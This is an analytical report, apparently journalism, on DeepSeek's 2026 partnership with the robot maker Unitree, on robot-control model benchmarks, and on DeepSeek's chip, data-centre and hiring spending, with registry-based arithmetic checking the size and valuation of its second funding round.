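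However, training models for another company would be a new line of business for DeepSeek, which earned nearly all its revenue from its API. It was also short of computing power in August, and any chips it used for Unitree's models would be unavailable for its own. Advice on model design would require far fewer resources, which may be why Wang mostly described help with architecture and infrastructure. For 140.8 million yuan, DeepSeek got a reason to start that work and a share in Unitree's success if it went well, without committing engineers or chips in advance.

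## What DeepSeek's models could add to Unitree's robots

By early December 2026, four months after signing their memorandum, DeepSeek and Unitree had announced no joint model, product or robot order. The technical case for working together is still reasonable. Unitree's robots move well but can't yet reliably follow an instruction in an unfamiliar room, and general AI models became much better at controlling robots that autumn. However, American models produced the best published results, and Unitree has built its own robot models on Alibaba's models.

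### Balance and understanding

Unitree's G1 humanoid has 29 joints, which its software must adjust continuously to keep it upright as it moves, because a small error can quickly make it fall. Unitree does this well. Its robots run and perform in formation on television, and it shipped more than 5,500 humanoids in 2025, according to Song. In a video from 7 September, a G1 blocked a human boxer's punch, stepped back from a kick and hit back, with no visible remote control. Diankeji's *宇树开源了新大脑，机器人开始先预判再动手* (2026) points out that the setting and the opponent's moves were fairly controlled.

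The robot also has to turn an instruction into the right actions in a place it has never been. A dance routine is the same every time, but to fetch a cup in an unfamiliar kitchen, the robot has to find the cup, reach it without knocking over the bottle next to it, and notice if the cup slips. Wang Xingxing's test for a breakthrough is a robot that completes 80% of tasks in 80% of unfamiliar settings from one spoken or written instruction. In August he thought this would take at least two or three years and perhaps ten. By October he had cut the minimum to one or two years because his team had tried OpenAI's GPT-6 on several robots and liked the results, according to DoNews's *宇树与DeepSeek，相向而行* (2026).

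### One instruction, step by step

Many developers approach the second problem with a vision-language-action model, which takes in images and an instruction and outputs robot movements. Unitree's newest published model, UnifoLM-WLA-1.0, adds a prediction step to this design. If someone tells a G1 to put a cup in the sink, the process runs roughly as follows:

1. Cameras on the robot's head and wrists photograph the kitchen. Software cuts each picture into small patches and turns them into tokens, which for a model are lists of numbers. It does the same with the words of the instruction.
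2. A pretrained vision-language model processes the image and text tokens together. Its earlier training on pictures and text lets it match the word "cup" to the right part of the image and distinguish the sink from the counter.
3. The model predicts which parts of the scene will change: the cup, the hand and the bit of counter behind the cup. Some other designs generate a complete picture of the future, including walls and cupboards that stay the same, which takes more computing power.
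4. An action part turns this information into a short stretch of movement. It produces separate instructions for the position of the hand, the fingers and the lower body, all on the same timeline, so that the fingers close when the hand reaches the cup.
5. A fast controller converts the movement into motor commands and keeps the robot balanced as it leans forward and lifts the cup.

The cameras then take new pictures, and the cycle repeats until the cup is in the sink. If the cup slips, the next pictures show it, and the model can correct the movement.

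The fast controller is necessary because the rest of the cycle is too slow to keep the robot balanced. An earlier Unitree model, WVLA2.0, takes about 90 milliseconds per cycle on the G1's own computer, or about 11 cycles a second, according to Zimubang's *王兴兴“错配”梁文锋？* (2026). *Claude plays robotics* (Berman, Ilie and colleagues, 2026), a series of tests published by Anthropic, estimates that controlling a legged robot's joints in real time takes about 83 commands a second. At that rate, the controller sends seven or eight commands during each cycle of the larger model.

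### What each company brings

Unitree has developed a series of AI models for its robots. The table draws on the company's pages *UnifoLM-WMA-0* and *UnifoLM-VLA-0* (2026), and on Zimubang, Diankeji and IT Home's *宇树发布UnifoLM-OminiA-0.3模型，支持全模态交互理解* (2026).

| Date | Model | What it does | Reported use |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | UnifoLM-WMA-0 | predicts how a scene changes when the robot acts | simulation, or help in choosing actions |
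| January 2026 | UnifoLM-VLA-0 | turns images and instructions into movements | 12 categories of task |
| May 2026 | WVLA2.0 | plans several steps ahead on the robot's own computer | six tasks in a row in a meeting room |
| July 2026 | UnifoLM-OminiA-0.3 | handles household and care tasks | putting a plate in a dishwasher, adjusting a bed |
| September 2026 | UnifoLM-WLA-1.0 | combines prediction, language and movement | 54 tabletop and 10 whole-body tasks |

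Unitree tested all 64 of WLA-1.0's tasks on its own G1 robot, but a list of tasks doesn't show how often a robot completes them. Unitree also published scores for the model's visual reasoning part, which beat GPT-6 Astra by 82 to 69 on a test of finding suitable places to put objects. Diankeji cautions that the scores come from different reports and test set-ups, and that such tests measure perception, not success at physical tasks.

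Unitree built VLA-0 and the visual reasoning part of WLA-1.0 from Qwen, Alibaba's family of open-weight models. Its IPO plan earmarked 2.02 billion yuan for robot models and 1.11 billion for robot hardware. The model budget is meant to cover computing power, data collection and training systems as well as the models themselves.

DeepSeek is strongest in language, code, mathematics and reasoning. It has also published models that process images and text together, such as VL2. A vision-language model can handle the first two steps of the cup task but has no component that produces actions. In August Ifeng reported that DeepSeek had not built VL2 into its main commercial products. The company has since added image input to an experimental version of V4 Flash, and V4.1 Flash can process images without a separate model, according to DoNews.

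Unitree doesn't need a special agreement to use DeepSeek's open-weight models, and neither do its competitors. Zhipingfang, another Chinese robot company, has already used DeepSeek technology in the model behind its AlphaBot 2, Zimubang reports. Through the partnership, Unitree could get help from DeepSeek's engineers. Song argues that their experience with model design and large training runs is worth more to Unitree than access to DeepSeek's API.

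### Where robot data comes from

Language models learn from text that people have already written for other reasons. No comparable archive exists of robots picking up cups, recording every joint angle and what happened when the grip was slightly wrong. Someone has to produce that data, usually by teleoperation, in which a person steers the robot through a task while it records its camera footage and movements.

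WLA-1.0 used about 2,500 hours of data from real robots. One robot recording continuously would need 104 days to produce that much. A hundred robots working eight hours a day could do it in just over three days if every hour were usable. Diankeji notes that an hour of teleoperation yields less than an hour of good data, because people have to remove failed attempts and label the rest, and the machines wear out.

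Unitree can supply DeepSeek with robots, but DeepSeek could also buy G1s itself. It could start experimenting without Unitree's private data by using HIW-500, a public dataset that Unitree helped produce with Hugging Face and BitRobot. The dataset contains more than 500 hours of data from teleoperated G1s working in real homes. Zimubang suggests that DeepSeek may need Unitree more than Unitree needs DeepSeek, but this seems at odds with DeepSeek's easy access to both robots and data.

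Simulation is a cheaper source of training data. Unitree designed WMA-0 to generate video of what would happen after a robot's planned movements, so it can produce training data without moving a real machine. However, friction, weight and lighting in the simulation may differ from those in the real world, so a robot that picks up a simulated cup every time can still fail to grip a real one.

Some developers instead use video of people, which is plentiful and cheap, but they must translate the movements because human hands and bodies differ from a robot's. A test by the American robot maker Figure, described by DoNews, suggests that training on human behaviour can help robots considerably in unfamiliar places. Figure sent robots into 30 homes where it had collected no training data and had them pick up toys, make beds and fold towels. Its Helix 2.5 model, pretrained on data about human behaviour,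 completed 56% of the tasks. A version trained in the same way but without that pretraining completed 9%. To pass the toy task, the robot had to put all 13 to 15 toys in the basket, and any intervention by safety staff counted as a failure.

Figure ran the test on its own product, so the 56% may overstate its performance. The comparison between the two versions is more informative because they differed only in pretraining. It supports the idea that large amounts of data from outside robotics can help a robot in a new home. But that data was about human behaviour, and DeepSeek has worked mainly with text.

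### Whether a language model's skill carries over

The main technical objection to the partnership is that a model can describe how to pick up a cup without being able to do it. Tests that Berman and colleagues published in July 2026 lend this some support. Language models directly controlled a simulated arm in kitchen tasks such as putting a plate on a stove, and received new images and readings from the gripper's force sensors after each movement. The best model, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, completed 5.5% of the tasks, and several models completed none. In other tests, no model got a fallen G1 to stand up even once, although the researchers paused the simulation while the model chose its next command.

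The same researchers then paired the language models with MolmoAct, a vision-language-action model trained to move the arm. MolmoAct proposed each movement, and the language model could accept, change or replace it. The pairs had much higher success rates than the language models alone, but every pair did worse than MolmoAct alone, because the language models overrode good movements. On three new tasks that MolmoAct could not do at all, several pairs had some success, and Mythos Preview solved a significant portion. A general model may therefore be most useful when a task is unfamiliar to the robot's own model.

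Giving Mythos Preview a pointer that reported the object and distance at any spot in the picture raised its success rate under direct control from 6% to 32% on ten of the tasks. The model had apparently struggled to locate things precisely. Unitree has trained the visual reasoning part of WLA-1.0 for that kind of job, so a DeepSeek model could plan the task while Unitree's model located objects and moved the robot's hand.

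Newer models have weakened the objection considerably. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, and *OpenAI’s Astra model is shockingly good at robotics* (Williams, 2026) describes how, within weeks, it had painted a picture of the Golden Gate Bridge with a cheap robot arm. In a test on a real arm by Robocurve, an independent benchmarking group, Astra put a block in a bowl in 19 of 20 attempts, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 did so in 8. But Astra fit a puzzle piece into its slot, which requires much more precise positioning, in only 10% of attempts, according to CNFOL's *7项评测领先开源模型，宇树科技开源具身基座模型让人形机器人“理解世界”* (2026).

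The robotics company XDOF ran a broader test, in which a two-armed robot attempted 16 tasks 30 times each, including handling cloth and using tools. QbitAI's *GPT-6.2 Astra再次暴击具身模型* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 19.6% of attempts and GPT-6.2 Astra, two months later, in 41.2%. The newer model also unfolded a T-shirt, which no model had managed in 143 earlier attempts. Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026) reports that by late November, language models held the top two places in an index of robot control, ahead of every model designed specifically for robots. Robots were still slow, though, and most tasks in tests on real machines remained unsolved.

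None of these results involves a DeepSeek model. If the 12-to-18-month lag Liang gave in the leaked transcript also applies to robot control, DeepSeek would match the first Astra model between September 2027 and March 2028. That would be before the lock-up on DeepSeek's Unitree stake ends, but Unitree would have to wait for capabilities its foreign competitors can already buy.

### Speed on the robot

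Large models are also slow. Berman and colleagues found that even without extended reasoning, language models could issue a command only every 2.5 to 5 seconds, while a legged robot needs 83 a second. Astra was faster but still too slow to control a four-legged robot's walking directly. Its attempt, at 50 commands a second, lasted five seconds, according to Jiqizhixin's *机器人领域的OpenAI，竟然是OpenAI自己？* (2026).

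Size is part of the problem. Even V4 Flash has about 47 times as many parameters as WLA-1.0, which has 6 billion. The G1's onboard computer can run a small model like WVLA2.0 quickly enough, but Zimubang says doing so leaves no capacity for long chains of reasoning.

The usual solution is for a large model in a data centre to plan the task, a smaller one on the robot to produce the movements, and the fast controller to keep the robot upright. Google uses a similar arrangement, DoNews reports. When a user asked a Spot robot to fetch popcorn, Google's Gemini Robotics ER 2 planned the job and used the robot's own navigation and arm controls to carry it out. A pause of a few seconds is tolerable before a robot starts washing dishes. But the planner depends on a network connection, so the robot must be able to stop safely if the connection fails.

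DeepSeek could instead help train a small model that runs on the robot. Physical Intelligence, an American developer of robot models, found that some ways of training a vision-language model together with the part that controls movement made robots more likely to fail to follow spoken or written instructions and less able to use what the model had already learned. DeepSeek would have to add movement control without losing the reasoning that made its model useful to Unitree.

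### Competitors and the example of Figure

Several companies have a head start because they train robot models directly. Skild AI filmed a person potting a plant, and 11 minutes after filming began, a robot was attempting the job on its own, without the company retraining its model. The robot used a cup of water because it didn't have the watering can the person had used. Skild also reported $50 million of revenue in the ten months after its first commercial deployment, about 90% of it from handling objects. Google and Nvidia have their own robot models, and OpenAI moved its video-generation team into robotics in June.

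Unitree can work with any model developer. It gives DeepSeek priority only when competing offers are equal, according to DoNews. The model Wang has publicly praised is GPT-6. DeepSeek's best argument may be that its models are Chinese and Unitree can run them on its own machines. A Chinese company that relied on an American model could lose access if relations between the two countries worsened.

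In 2024 Figure signed a similar three-year agreement with OpenAI, which had also invested in the company, to develop models for humanoids. Within weeks its robot could describe what it saw and answer questions with a delay of two or three seconds. Figure ended the agreement after about a year. Its founder, Brett Adcock, said a robot company could outsource neither its AI nor its hardware. OpenAI was by then rebuilding its own robotics team, which Zimubang considers the more likely reason for the break. Unitree would face the same problem if DeepSeek decided to compete with it.

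The two founders also disagree about how to reach AGI. In remarks quoted by Zimubang, Liang puts robots last, after models have learned to improve themselves, and says that world models, which predict how physical scenes change, are not part of DeepSeek's core work. Wang said in 2024 that robots were the most effective route to AGI and that OpenAI was probably heading in the wrong direction. His enthusiasm for GPT-6 suggests he has moved closer to Liang's view, and he told an industry fair in the autumn that his biggest mistake had been not believing in AI enough.

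### The results by December 2026

According to Ifeng, the two companies said when they announced the deal that its results would show in their joint work on models. No joint model had appeared by 7 December, when Cheng (2026) reviewed DeepSeek's moves into robotics in *DeepSeek悄悄投了一家机器人新公司*. Five weeks after signing the memorandum, Unitree released WLA-1.0, which was based on Qwen. The use of Qwen is weak evidence about the partnership, because Unitree must have done much of the work before August.

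DeepSeek has been more active elsewhere. It advertised two jobs that mention robots, one for an image-understanding researcher and one for an engineer working on data for AI agents. Cheng does not name anyone hired for either job. On 3 December, company records showed that DeepSeek had taken a 1.25% stake in Shanghai Wenyu Wali, a company founded in August whose registered business includes developing and selling robots. DeepSeek also joined the first funding round of Lige Wanwu, whose founder, Yu Tao, used to lead work on foundation models at the robot maker LimX Dynamics.

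The largest of these deals may be Winverse AI. In October Bloomberg reported that DeepSeek planned to lead Winverse's seed round of tens of millions of dollars, possibly more than DeepSeek had paid for its Unitree shares. Winverse's founder, Hu Han, previously ran the Tencent team that developed vision-language and robot models, so DeepSeek is backing people with the robot experience it lacks. They could help it build a model that is useful to Unitree, but DeepSeek could sell the same model to every other robot maker.

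## What the money is meant to buy: chips, data centres and staff

DeepSeek has spent far more on computing than on robot investments. From January to July 2026 it put about 11 billion yuan into AI infrastructure, 78 times the price of its Unitree stake, and it plans to build a data centre of about one gigawatt in Inner Mongolia. At October prices, all 105.5 billion yuan from the second round would buy only about 44,000 Nvidia B300 chips, fewer than Liang reportedly thinks the largest models need. Huawei's chips appear to be far cheaper, but Huawei can't make enough of them.

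DeepSeek has published figures on how its models run on Huawei's chips and has advertised job openings. The other details, including those about the spending, the data centre and the chip order, come from unnamed sources, cited mostly by Bloomberg and The Information.

### Why low training costs still require expensive equipment

DeepSeek's reputation for thrift rests largely on V3's final training run, which it valued at $5.576 million by assuming a rent of $2 per chip-hour. The computation in such a run grows roughly with the number of parameters a model uses for each token, multiplied by the number of tokens it learns from. Suppose a new model has four times V3's active parameters and learns from four times as much text. It needs 16 times the computation:

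2.788 million chip-hours × 16 = 44.6 million chip-hours

Training V3 took 2,048 chips about 57 days. The same chips would need two and a half years to train the larger model, and competitors would have overtaken it long before then. To finish in 57 days, DeepSeek would need about 33,000 chips. The rent would still be only $89 million, but DeepSeek could rent them only if someone owned a cluster of that size and let it use the whole cluster. The company also needs chips for the many experiments before a final run, which the V3 figure excluded.

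An analyst quoted in Global Times' *DeepSeek plans to raise $15b in new funding round* (2026) believed DeepSeek was already training models with more than 2 trillion parameters, up from 1.6 trillion in V4 Pro. The analyst expected most leading Chinese models to reach 5 to 8 trillion in 2027. Costs may rise more slowly than these totals, because computation depends on the number of parameters active for each token.

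Serving users is a separate expense that continues for as long as people use the model. Requests have become very long, largely because of coding agents. Ifeng Tech reports that the average request to V4.1 Flash on DeepSeek's Huawei machines contains about 98,000 tokens, roughly the length of a novel. Because 97.2% of that comes from the cache, the chips process only about 2,800 tokens afresh. Without caching, DeepSeek would need far more hardware to serve the same customers.

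### From rented servers to a site of its own

Zhang Yaqi reported in *报道：DeepSeek前七个月营收4.75亿元、同比增长10倍，API毛利率达82.9%* that the 11 billion yuan covers both rented servers and purchased chips. DeepSeek spent about 1.2 billion yuan in all of 2025, so its average monthly spending rose almost sixteenfold, from 100 million yuan to nearly 1.6 billion.

Most of this spending had not yet reached the company's reported costs, which were about 1.2 billion yuan for the same seven months. Nearly 10 billion yuan presumably went on chips that DeepSeek will write off over several years and on rent it paid in advance. If it spreads that sum over five years, its costs will rise by about 2 billion yuan a year, more than its annual loss at the pace of early 2026. The spending is also a better guide than losses to how long the funding will last. The first round's 50 billion yuan would cover decades of losses but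 only 32 months of infrastructure spending at the 2026 rate.

Bloomberg reported on 30 July that DeepSeek was developing a one-gigawatt site at Ulanqab, a city about 350 kilometres from Beijing. According to *DeepSeek построит собственный гигаваттный ИИ ЦОД во Внутренней Монголии* (2026), ServerNews's Russian summary of that report, the company hopes to start up at least part of the site in late 2027 or early 2028 and will keep renting capacity elsewhere. China Money Network also reported a planned capacity increase of about one gigawatt. DeepSeek has not acknowledged the project.

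Owning a site makes sense for a company that runs its machines day and night for research. The company doesn't have to pay a landlord's margin or compete with other tenants when capacity is short, but it bears the loss if its chips go out of date sooner than expected.

Ulanqab offers cheap land and electricity, and its average temperature of about 5°C reduces the cost of cooling. More than a dozen companies plan data centres there. On 6 August one of them, the green technology group Envision, opened a campus with a planned capacity of two gigawatts, according to Global Times' *Envision, DeepSeek’s Ulanqab pivot taps China’s energy strengths, natl plan* (2026). ServerNews notes that some of the data centres built under China's programme to move computing west stand idle, so finding a building and a power supply is probably the easier part of DeepSeek's plan.

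Gigawatts measure the electricity a site can use, and its computing power depends on the chips inside. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, estimates that one gigawatt filled with the most advanced chips costs about $50 billion (about 334 billion yuan), which is more than twice what DeepSeek raised in both rounds together. Chinese data centres usually cost much less than American ones, but only if their owners can avoid paying Chinese prices for Nvidia's chips.

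### What the second round would buy from Nvidia

During the second round, the Chinese price of a server with eight B300 chips rose from about 15 million to 19 million yuan. The Information's *Behind DeepSeek’s $16 Billion Funding*, cited by Zhidongxi, attributed these figures to two people with knowledge of the matter. The table shows how many complete servers DeepSeek could buy with the original target and the final amount if it spent nothing on buildings, electricity or networks.

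| Money available | Price per server | Servers | B300 chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 billion yuan | 15 million yuan | 3,333 | 26,664 |
| 50 billion yuan | 19 million yuan | 2,631 | 21,048 |
| 105.5 billion yuan | 15 million yuan | 7,033 | 56,264 |
| 105.5 billion yuan | 19 million yuan | 5,552 | 44,416 |

The Information reported that DeepSeek doubled the round partly because of the higher chip price, but that can explain only part of the increase. At the lower price, 50 billion yuan would have bought 3,333 servers. The same number cost 63.3 billion yuan at the higher price, or 13.3 billion more, while DeepSeek raised an extra 55.5 billion. According to the same report, it also wanted a reserve in case the AI boom ended.

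In the leaked transcript, Liang suggested that training a model as large as the world's biggest would take about 50,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips or 200,000 of Huawei's Ascend 950s, according to the Serbian site Streberi's *DeepSeek: 1 NVIDIA GB300 GPU = 4 Huawei Ascend 950 GPUs* (2026). GB300 systems use the same graphics processors as B300 servers, so 50,000 chips correspond to 6,250 B300 servers, which would cost 119 billion yuan at the October price. DeepSeek could not have afforded them with either round alone, but with both it would have about 37 billion yuan left, before subtracting what it had already spent.

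Such a cluster would still be small by American standards. Nvidia rates its own eight-chip B300 system at about 14 kilowatts, so the 5,552 servers in the last row would draw about 78 megawatts. The largest American projects that ServerNews mentions are designed for 3 to 5 gigawatts. Servers bought with all the money from the second round would therefore use about 3% of the power of a three-gigawatt site.

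By the same arithmetic, an all-Nvidia site at Ulanqab looks unaffordable. If cooling and other equipment used a quarter of one gigawatt, the rest could run about 54,000 servers. At 19 million yuan each, they would cost about 1 trillion yuan, nearly ten times what DeepSeek raised in the second round.

The price is high because of American export controls. Companies need a licence from the United States government to sell advanced AI chips to China, and Nvidia can't legally sell its most capable ones there. A global shortage of memory chips has also pushed prices up. Chinese buyers now pay more than five times as much for a B300 server as buyers in most other countries, so the price there must be less than 3.8 million yuan (about $570,000). At that lower price, DeepSeek could buy more than 220,000 chips with the money from the second round.

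None of the reports explains how DeepSeek would obtain B300s. According to ServerNews, the American administration believes the company has already used chips from Nvidia's Blackwell generation, which includes the B300, at a data centre in Inner Mongolia. Any plan that relies on buying such chips could fail if enforcement improved, however much money DeepSeek had.

### Huawei's chips for serving users

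In September Bloomberg reported that DeepSeek planned to install at least 160,000 Huawei Ascend 950DT chips at its Inner Mongolian site, where they would occupy only part of the space. Sizov (2026) writes in *DeepSeek планує велике замовлення на чіпи штучного інтелекту від Huawei*, a Ukrainian translation of the report, that no publicly known Ascend cluster is as large, though China may have several of that size by the time this one opens. According to The Next Web's *DeepSeek plans large Huawei chip order for new Inner Mongolia data centre*, nobody has disclosed whether DeepSeek has signed a contract.

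The order for 160,000 Ascend chips would cost about $2.56 billion, or $16,000 per chip, according to AsiaAI.FYI's *DeepSeek's Huawei Order* (2026). By Liang's ratio of four to one, these chips do the work of 40,000 of Nvidia's newest, which would cost 95 billion yuan in China, compared with about 17 billion for the Ascends. The Ascend figure is a rough estimate from a small newsletter, but the Ascends would still cost less if it were several times too low. The comparison may somewhat overstate Huawei's price advantage, because the Nvidia price includes complete servers and the Ascend price may not.

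The Next Web argues that DeepSeek can charge low prices partly because it doesn't have to buy Western hardware at Western prices. That may be true of its Huawei machines, but DeepSeek faces prices for Nvidia servers far above those in the West.

DeepSeek has already shown that Huawei's chips work for inference, the job of running a finished model for users. On 1 December it published the software it uses to run V4.1 Flash on the Ascend 950DT and said the chips were handling a large volume of live traffic, China Securities Journal reported. Half of all requests got their first token within 277 milliseconds, and each answer then arrived at about 138 tokens a second. DeepSeek put its revenue at about 118 yuan per chip per hour at off-peak prices.

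If a chip earned that much around the clock, it would bring in just over 1 million yuan a year. About 6,500 chips could produce the $1 billion in annualised revenue that Liang reported in September, and 160,000 could produce about 25 times as much. DeepSeek needs more than 6,500 because demand varies during the day and its free chatbot earns nothing. Still, an order of 160,000 makes sense only if DeepSeek expects far more traffic, much larger models, or both.

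Moving users to Huawei's chips would also free Nvidia chips for research, though not many. DeepSeek uses less than 30% of its computing power to run existing models. Moving all of that work to new Huawei machines would increase its training capacity by at most 43%.

### Training on Chinese chips

Training is harder to move to Chinese chips because thousands of chips must work on the same calculation for weeks, and a fault in the hardware or software can stop all of them. In *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute*, the research group Epoch AI described the software for Chinese chips as bug-prone, unstable and poorly documented. It expected that, for at least a few years, Chinese developers would keep choosing Western chips for training whenever they could get them.

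DeepSeek has tried to train earlier models on Huawei's chips but has so far depended on Nvidia's. One of Bloomberg's sources said DeepSeek had no current plan to train on the 950DT, even though Huawei designed the chip partly for training. But according to The Information's *DeepSeek Bets Big on Huawei Chips to Bypass U.S. Export Controls*, Liang apparently told investors that training on domestic chips was a major priority and that he expected Huawei to start delivering training chips as early as the fourth quarter of 2026.

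The two reports may describe different chips, or Liang may have been setting a goal that his engineers had no firm plan to meet yet. He was also raising money partly from state investors, who would have welcomed such a goal. But large-scale training on Chinese chips may already be possible. Cunningham's *The DeepSeek Leak and China’s AI Hardware Claims* reports that the delivery company Meituan claims to have trained a one-trillion-parameter model on 50,000 domestic chips.

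### A chip of its own

DeepSeek is also reportedly developing an inference chip. China Money Network (2026) wrote in July that DeepSeek had increased its hiring of chip designers, and The Next Web names SMIC, China's largest contract chipmaker, as DeepSeek's partner. A company that runs only its own models can design a chip without the circuits it doesn't need, which makes the chip cheaper to produce on the older manufacturing processes available in China.

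Designing its own chip would not give DeepSeek more manufacturing capacity, though. SMIC reportedly also makes Huawei's Ascend 950, and domain-b's *DeepSeek V4 puts Huawei Ascend 950PR at center of China’s AI race* identifies SMIC's limited advanced capacity as the main bottleneck for that chip. DeepSeek's chip would compete with Huawei's for production lines and probably for scarce memory. It would help mainly if DeepSeek could get more computing power than Huawei does from the same amount of silicon.

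SMIC and the memory maker CXMT both invested in the second round, so they have a reason to treat DeepSeek well. The financial news service Zhitong Caijing (2026) reported that DeepSeek had invested about 175 million yuan in CXMT's stock-market listing through its funds. No report says that either relationship guarantees DeepSeek a supply.

### Hiring people and keeping them

DeepSeek had about 300 employees in September 2026, when it advertised about 150 new posts, many of them for senior engineers. Zhitong Caijing reported that ByteDance and Xiaomi had recently hired away some of DeepSeek's researchers, and that DeepSeek wanted to use part of the new money to recruit and keep staff.

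Salaries are a small expense compared with chips. If each of the 150 recruits cost 3 million yuan a year, a generous assumption, the total would be 450 million yuan. DeepSeek spent that much on infrastructure about every nine days in the first seven months of the year. Losing a few experienced researchers could do damage out of proportion to their pay, because they know which experiments failed and why, and a competitor that hires them gains that knowledge.

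Share awards can make leaving expensive. For example, an engineer might receive options in June to buy 10 million yuan of DeepSeek shares at that month's price, with a quarter of the options becoming usable each year. At the August price, about 42% higher, the whole grant would carry a gain of 4.2 million yuan. If the engineer left after one year, they would keep a quarter of that gain and give up about 3.2 million yuan. A competitor would have to offer at least that much to compensate.

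None of the reports gives DeepSeek's actual terms. Huxiu mentioned an option pool worth 17.5 billion yuan in its account of the first round. If that figure is right, the pool averages 58 million yuan per employee, or 39 million after the planned hiring. Companies usually give senior researchers far more than others, however.

The outside investors helped make such awards credible by putting a price on the shares. While Liang's side owned everything, employees had to guess what their options were worth. They still can't sell easily, whereas Xiaomi can offer shares that trade on the Hong Kong exchange, and investors actively trade ByteDance's. Options also give staff little reason to stay if the valuation falls below the price at which they can buy shares.

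### Whether money or chips are the tighter limit

Money was a serious constraint in May, as Liang says in the leaked transcript. At 15 million yuan per server, 50 billion yuan would have bought only about half of the 50,000 chips he had in mind. The later doubling of the round also suggests that money mattered, since DeepSeek is unlikely to have sold more of the company for cash it couldn't use.

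But DeepSeek was short of money largely because chips were scarce. At the price outside China, the same 50,000 chips would have cost less than 24 billion yuan, about half of what it raised in June. TMTPost's *DeepSeek千亿融资曝光* (2026) argues that the company is now more likely to have a problem with computing power than with cash, and The Next Web agrees that money is not the immediate constraint.

The Huawei order is the clearest evidence for this view. Bloomberg's sources said DeepSeek wanted to buy more of Huawei's best chips, but Huawei lacked the capacity to make them. Shortages of components such as advanced memory would limit production of the 950DT to hundreds of thousands in 2026. Huawei also has other customers, so even the reported order could take more than a year to complete. An extra 50 billion yuan would not get DeepSeek the chips sooner unless it could outbid those customers.

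The other customers are much larger companies. ByteDance, Tencent and Alibaba all approached Huawei about new orders after V4's release in April, according to Reuters' *China Tech Firms Scramble for Huawei AI Chips after DeepSeek V4 Launch* (2026). DeepSeek encouraged these competitors to buy the hardware it needed by showing that its models ran well on Ascend chips. Huawei was reportedly aiming to ship about 750,000 chips of the 950 series in 2026, and DeepSeek's order equals more than a fifth of that.

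Supply should improve, but from a very low level. Huawei's main bottleneck is high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that sits beside an AI processor. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia has 73 times as much of it available as Huawei in 2026 and will have 11 times as much in 2028. Over the same period, Nvidia's lead in computing power per gigabyte of memory will grow from nearly 3 times to 9 times. Multiplying the two puts Nvidia's total output of computing power at about 200 times Huawei's in 2026 and about 100 times in 2028. DeepSeek's disadvantage is smaller, because Huawei sells mainly to China while Nvidia sells to most of the world. Even so, DeepSeek will probably still be short of chips when the Ulanqab site opens.

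American policy could change this faster than Huawei can. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit*, which argues for keeping the export controls, calculates that three million of Nvidia's older H200 chips would give China more computing power than it could produce itself until at least 2028. If the United States allowed sales on that scale, prices in China would probably fall towards those elsewhere, and how much DeepSeek had raised would matter much more.

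## October and November 2026: the round closes at twice its planned size

DeepSeek completed its second funding round on 22 October 2026. It had planned in August to raise 50 billion yuan but raised about 105.5 billion ($15.8 billion), according to unnamed sources. The company has not disclosed the amount, but a November entry in the company registry shows how many new shares it issued and who bought them, and the proportions of shares fit the reported amount almost exactly. They fit the reported post-money valuation of 615.5 billion yuan less well, and that valuation is probably about 10 billion yuan too high.

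### From 50 billion to 105.5 billion yuan

On 24 September The Information still reported a target of 50 billion yuan, according to Zhidongxi. By 6 October investors had committed about 80 billion yuan, or roughly $12 billion, according to Huxiu. On 22 October the Wall Street Journal reported that DeepSeek had completed a $15 billion round, nearly double its first target, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek reportedly raises $15 billion ahead of potential Shanghai IPO* (2026). Bloomberg and The Information reported about the same amount that day. The three newsrooms' sources may overlap, but their separate reports are better evidence than one story repeated by many websites.

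The more exact figure, 105.5 billion yuan from nearly 30 investors, first appeared on 30 October in The Information's *Behind DeepSeek's $16 Billion Funding*. The Chinese articles that carried it the same day, such as JRJ's *曝DeepSeek第二轮融资1055亿元* (2026), summarise that story. The figure is a more precise total for the same round; DeepSeek did not raise another 5 billion yuan in the week after the close.

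Reports differ on how much the round grew because they start from different figures. Huxiu writes that it reached ten times its first target, which was 10 billion yuan in July. Most other reports say it doubled, counting from August's figure of 50 billion yuan.

Yicai Global calls the round the largest venture financing ever secured by a Chinese AI company. The sum is modest by the standards of the leading American developers. Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $16.8 billion, according to Yicai, which is more than DeepSeek raised in the entire round.

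### What the company registry shows

DeepSeek's operating company updated its registry entry on 17 November to show a 21.1% increase in registered capital, from 16,447,496 to 19,918,707 yuan, TMTPost reported. A partnership called Hangzhou Chengyan, founded in August, took 3,438,974 yuan of the new capital and now holds 17.265% of DeepSeek.

The reported figures predict nearly the same stake:

105.5 ÷ 615.5 = 17.1%

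A round of 50 billion yuan at the August price would have given the new investors only 9.1% of the company. The registry therefore supports the larger amount, unless DeepSeek cut its price sharply.

Part of the small gap between 17.1% and 17.3% comes from the reported valuation. The registry also shows that Hangzhou Chengyan did not take all of the new capital. Another 32,237 yuan, or 0.16% of the company, went to another investor, almost certainly the National AI Industry Investment Fund. Red Star Capital's *31家出资主体现身，DeepSeek第二轮融资落地，或创国内AI行业最高纪录* (2026) names the fund among the investors, but the fund is not a partner in Hangzhou Chengyan, and it bought its first-round shares directly. With its part included, the new shares make up 17.4% of DeepSeek, which widens the gap slightly.

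The reported valuation also implies an odd starting point. Subtracting 105.5 billion from 615.5 billion leaves a pre-money valuation of 510 billion yuan, while people involved in the deal had consistently given about 500 billion. The registry can test both. DeepSeek issued new capital equal to 21.1% of the old, so at a single price per share the new money must equal 21.1% of the pre-money valuation:

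500 billion × 3,471,211 ÷ 16,447,496 = 105.5 billion yuan

The reported amount fits a pre-money valuation of 500 billion yuan and a post-money valuation of 605.5 billion yuan ($91 billion). At a pre-money valuation of 510 billion yuan, the same shares would have cost 107.6 billion yuan.

A stock-exchange announcement points the same way. Perfect World, a listed games company, had put money into a new fund that the venture capital firm Monolith set up. Huxiu reports that on 22 October Perfect World announced the fund's final size, 7.52 billion yuan. The fund holds 7.174% of Hangzhou Chengyan. Even if it spent everything it had on that share, all the partners together paid no more than 104.8 billion yuan, which puts DeepSeek's value at no more than 607 billion:

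7.52 ÷ 0.07174 = 104.8

104.8 ÷ 0.17265 = 607

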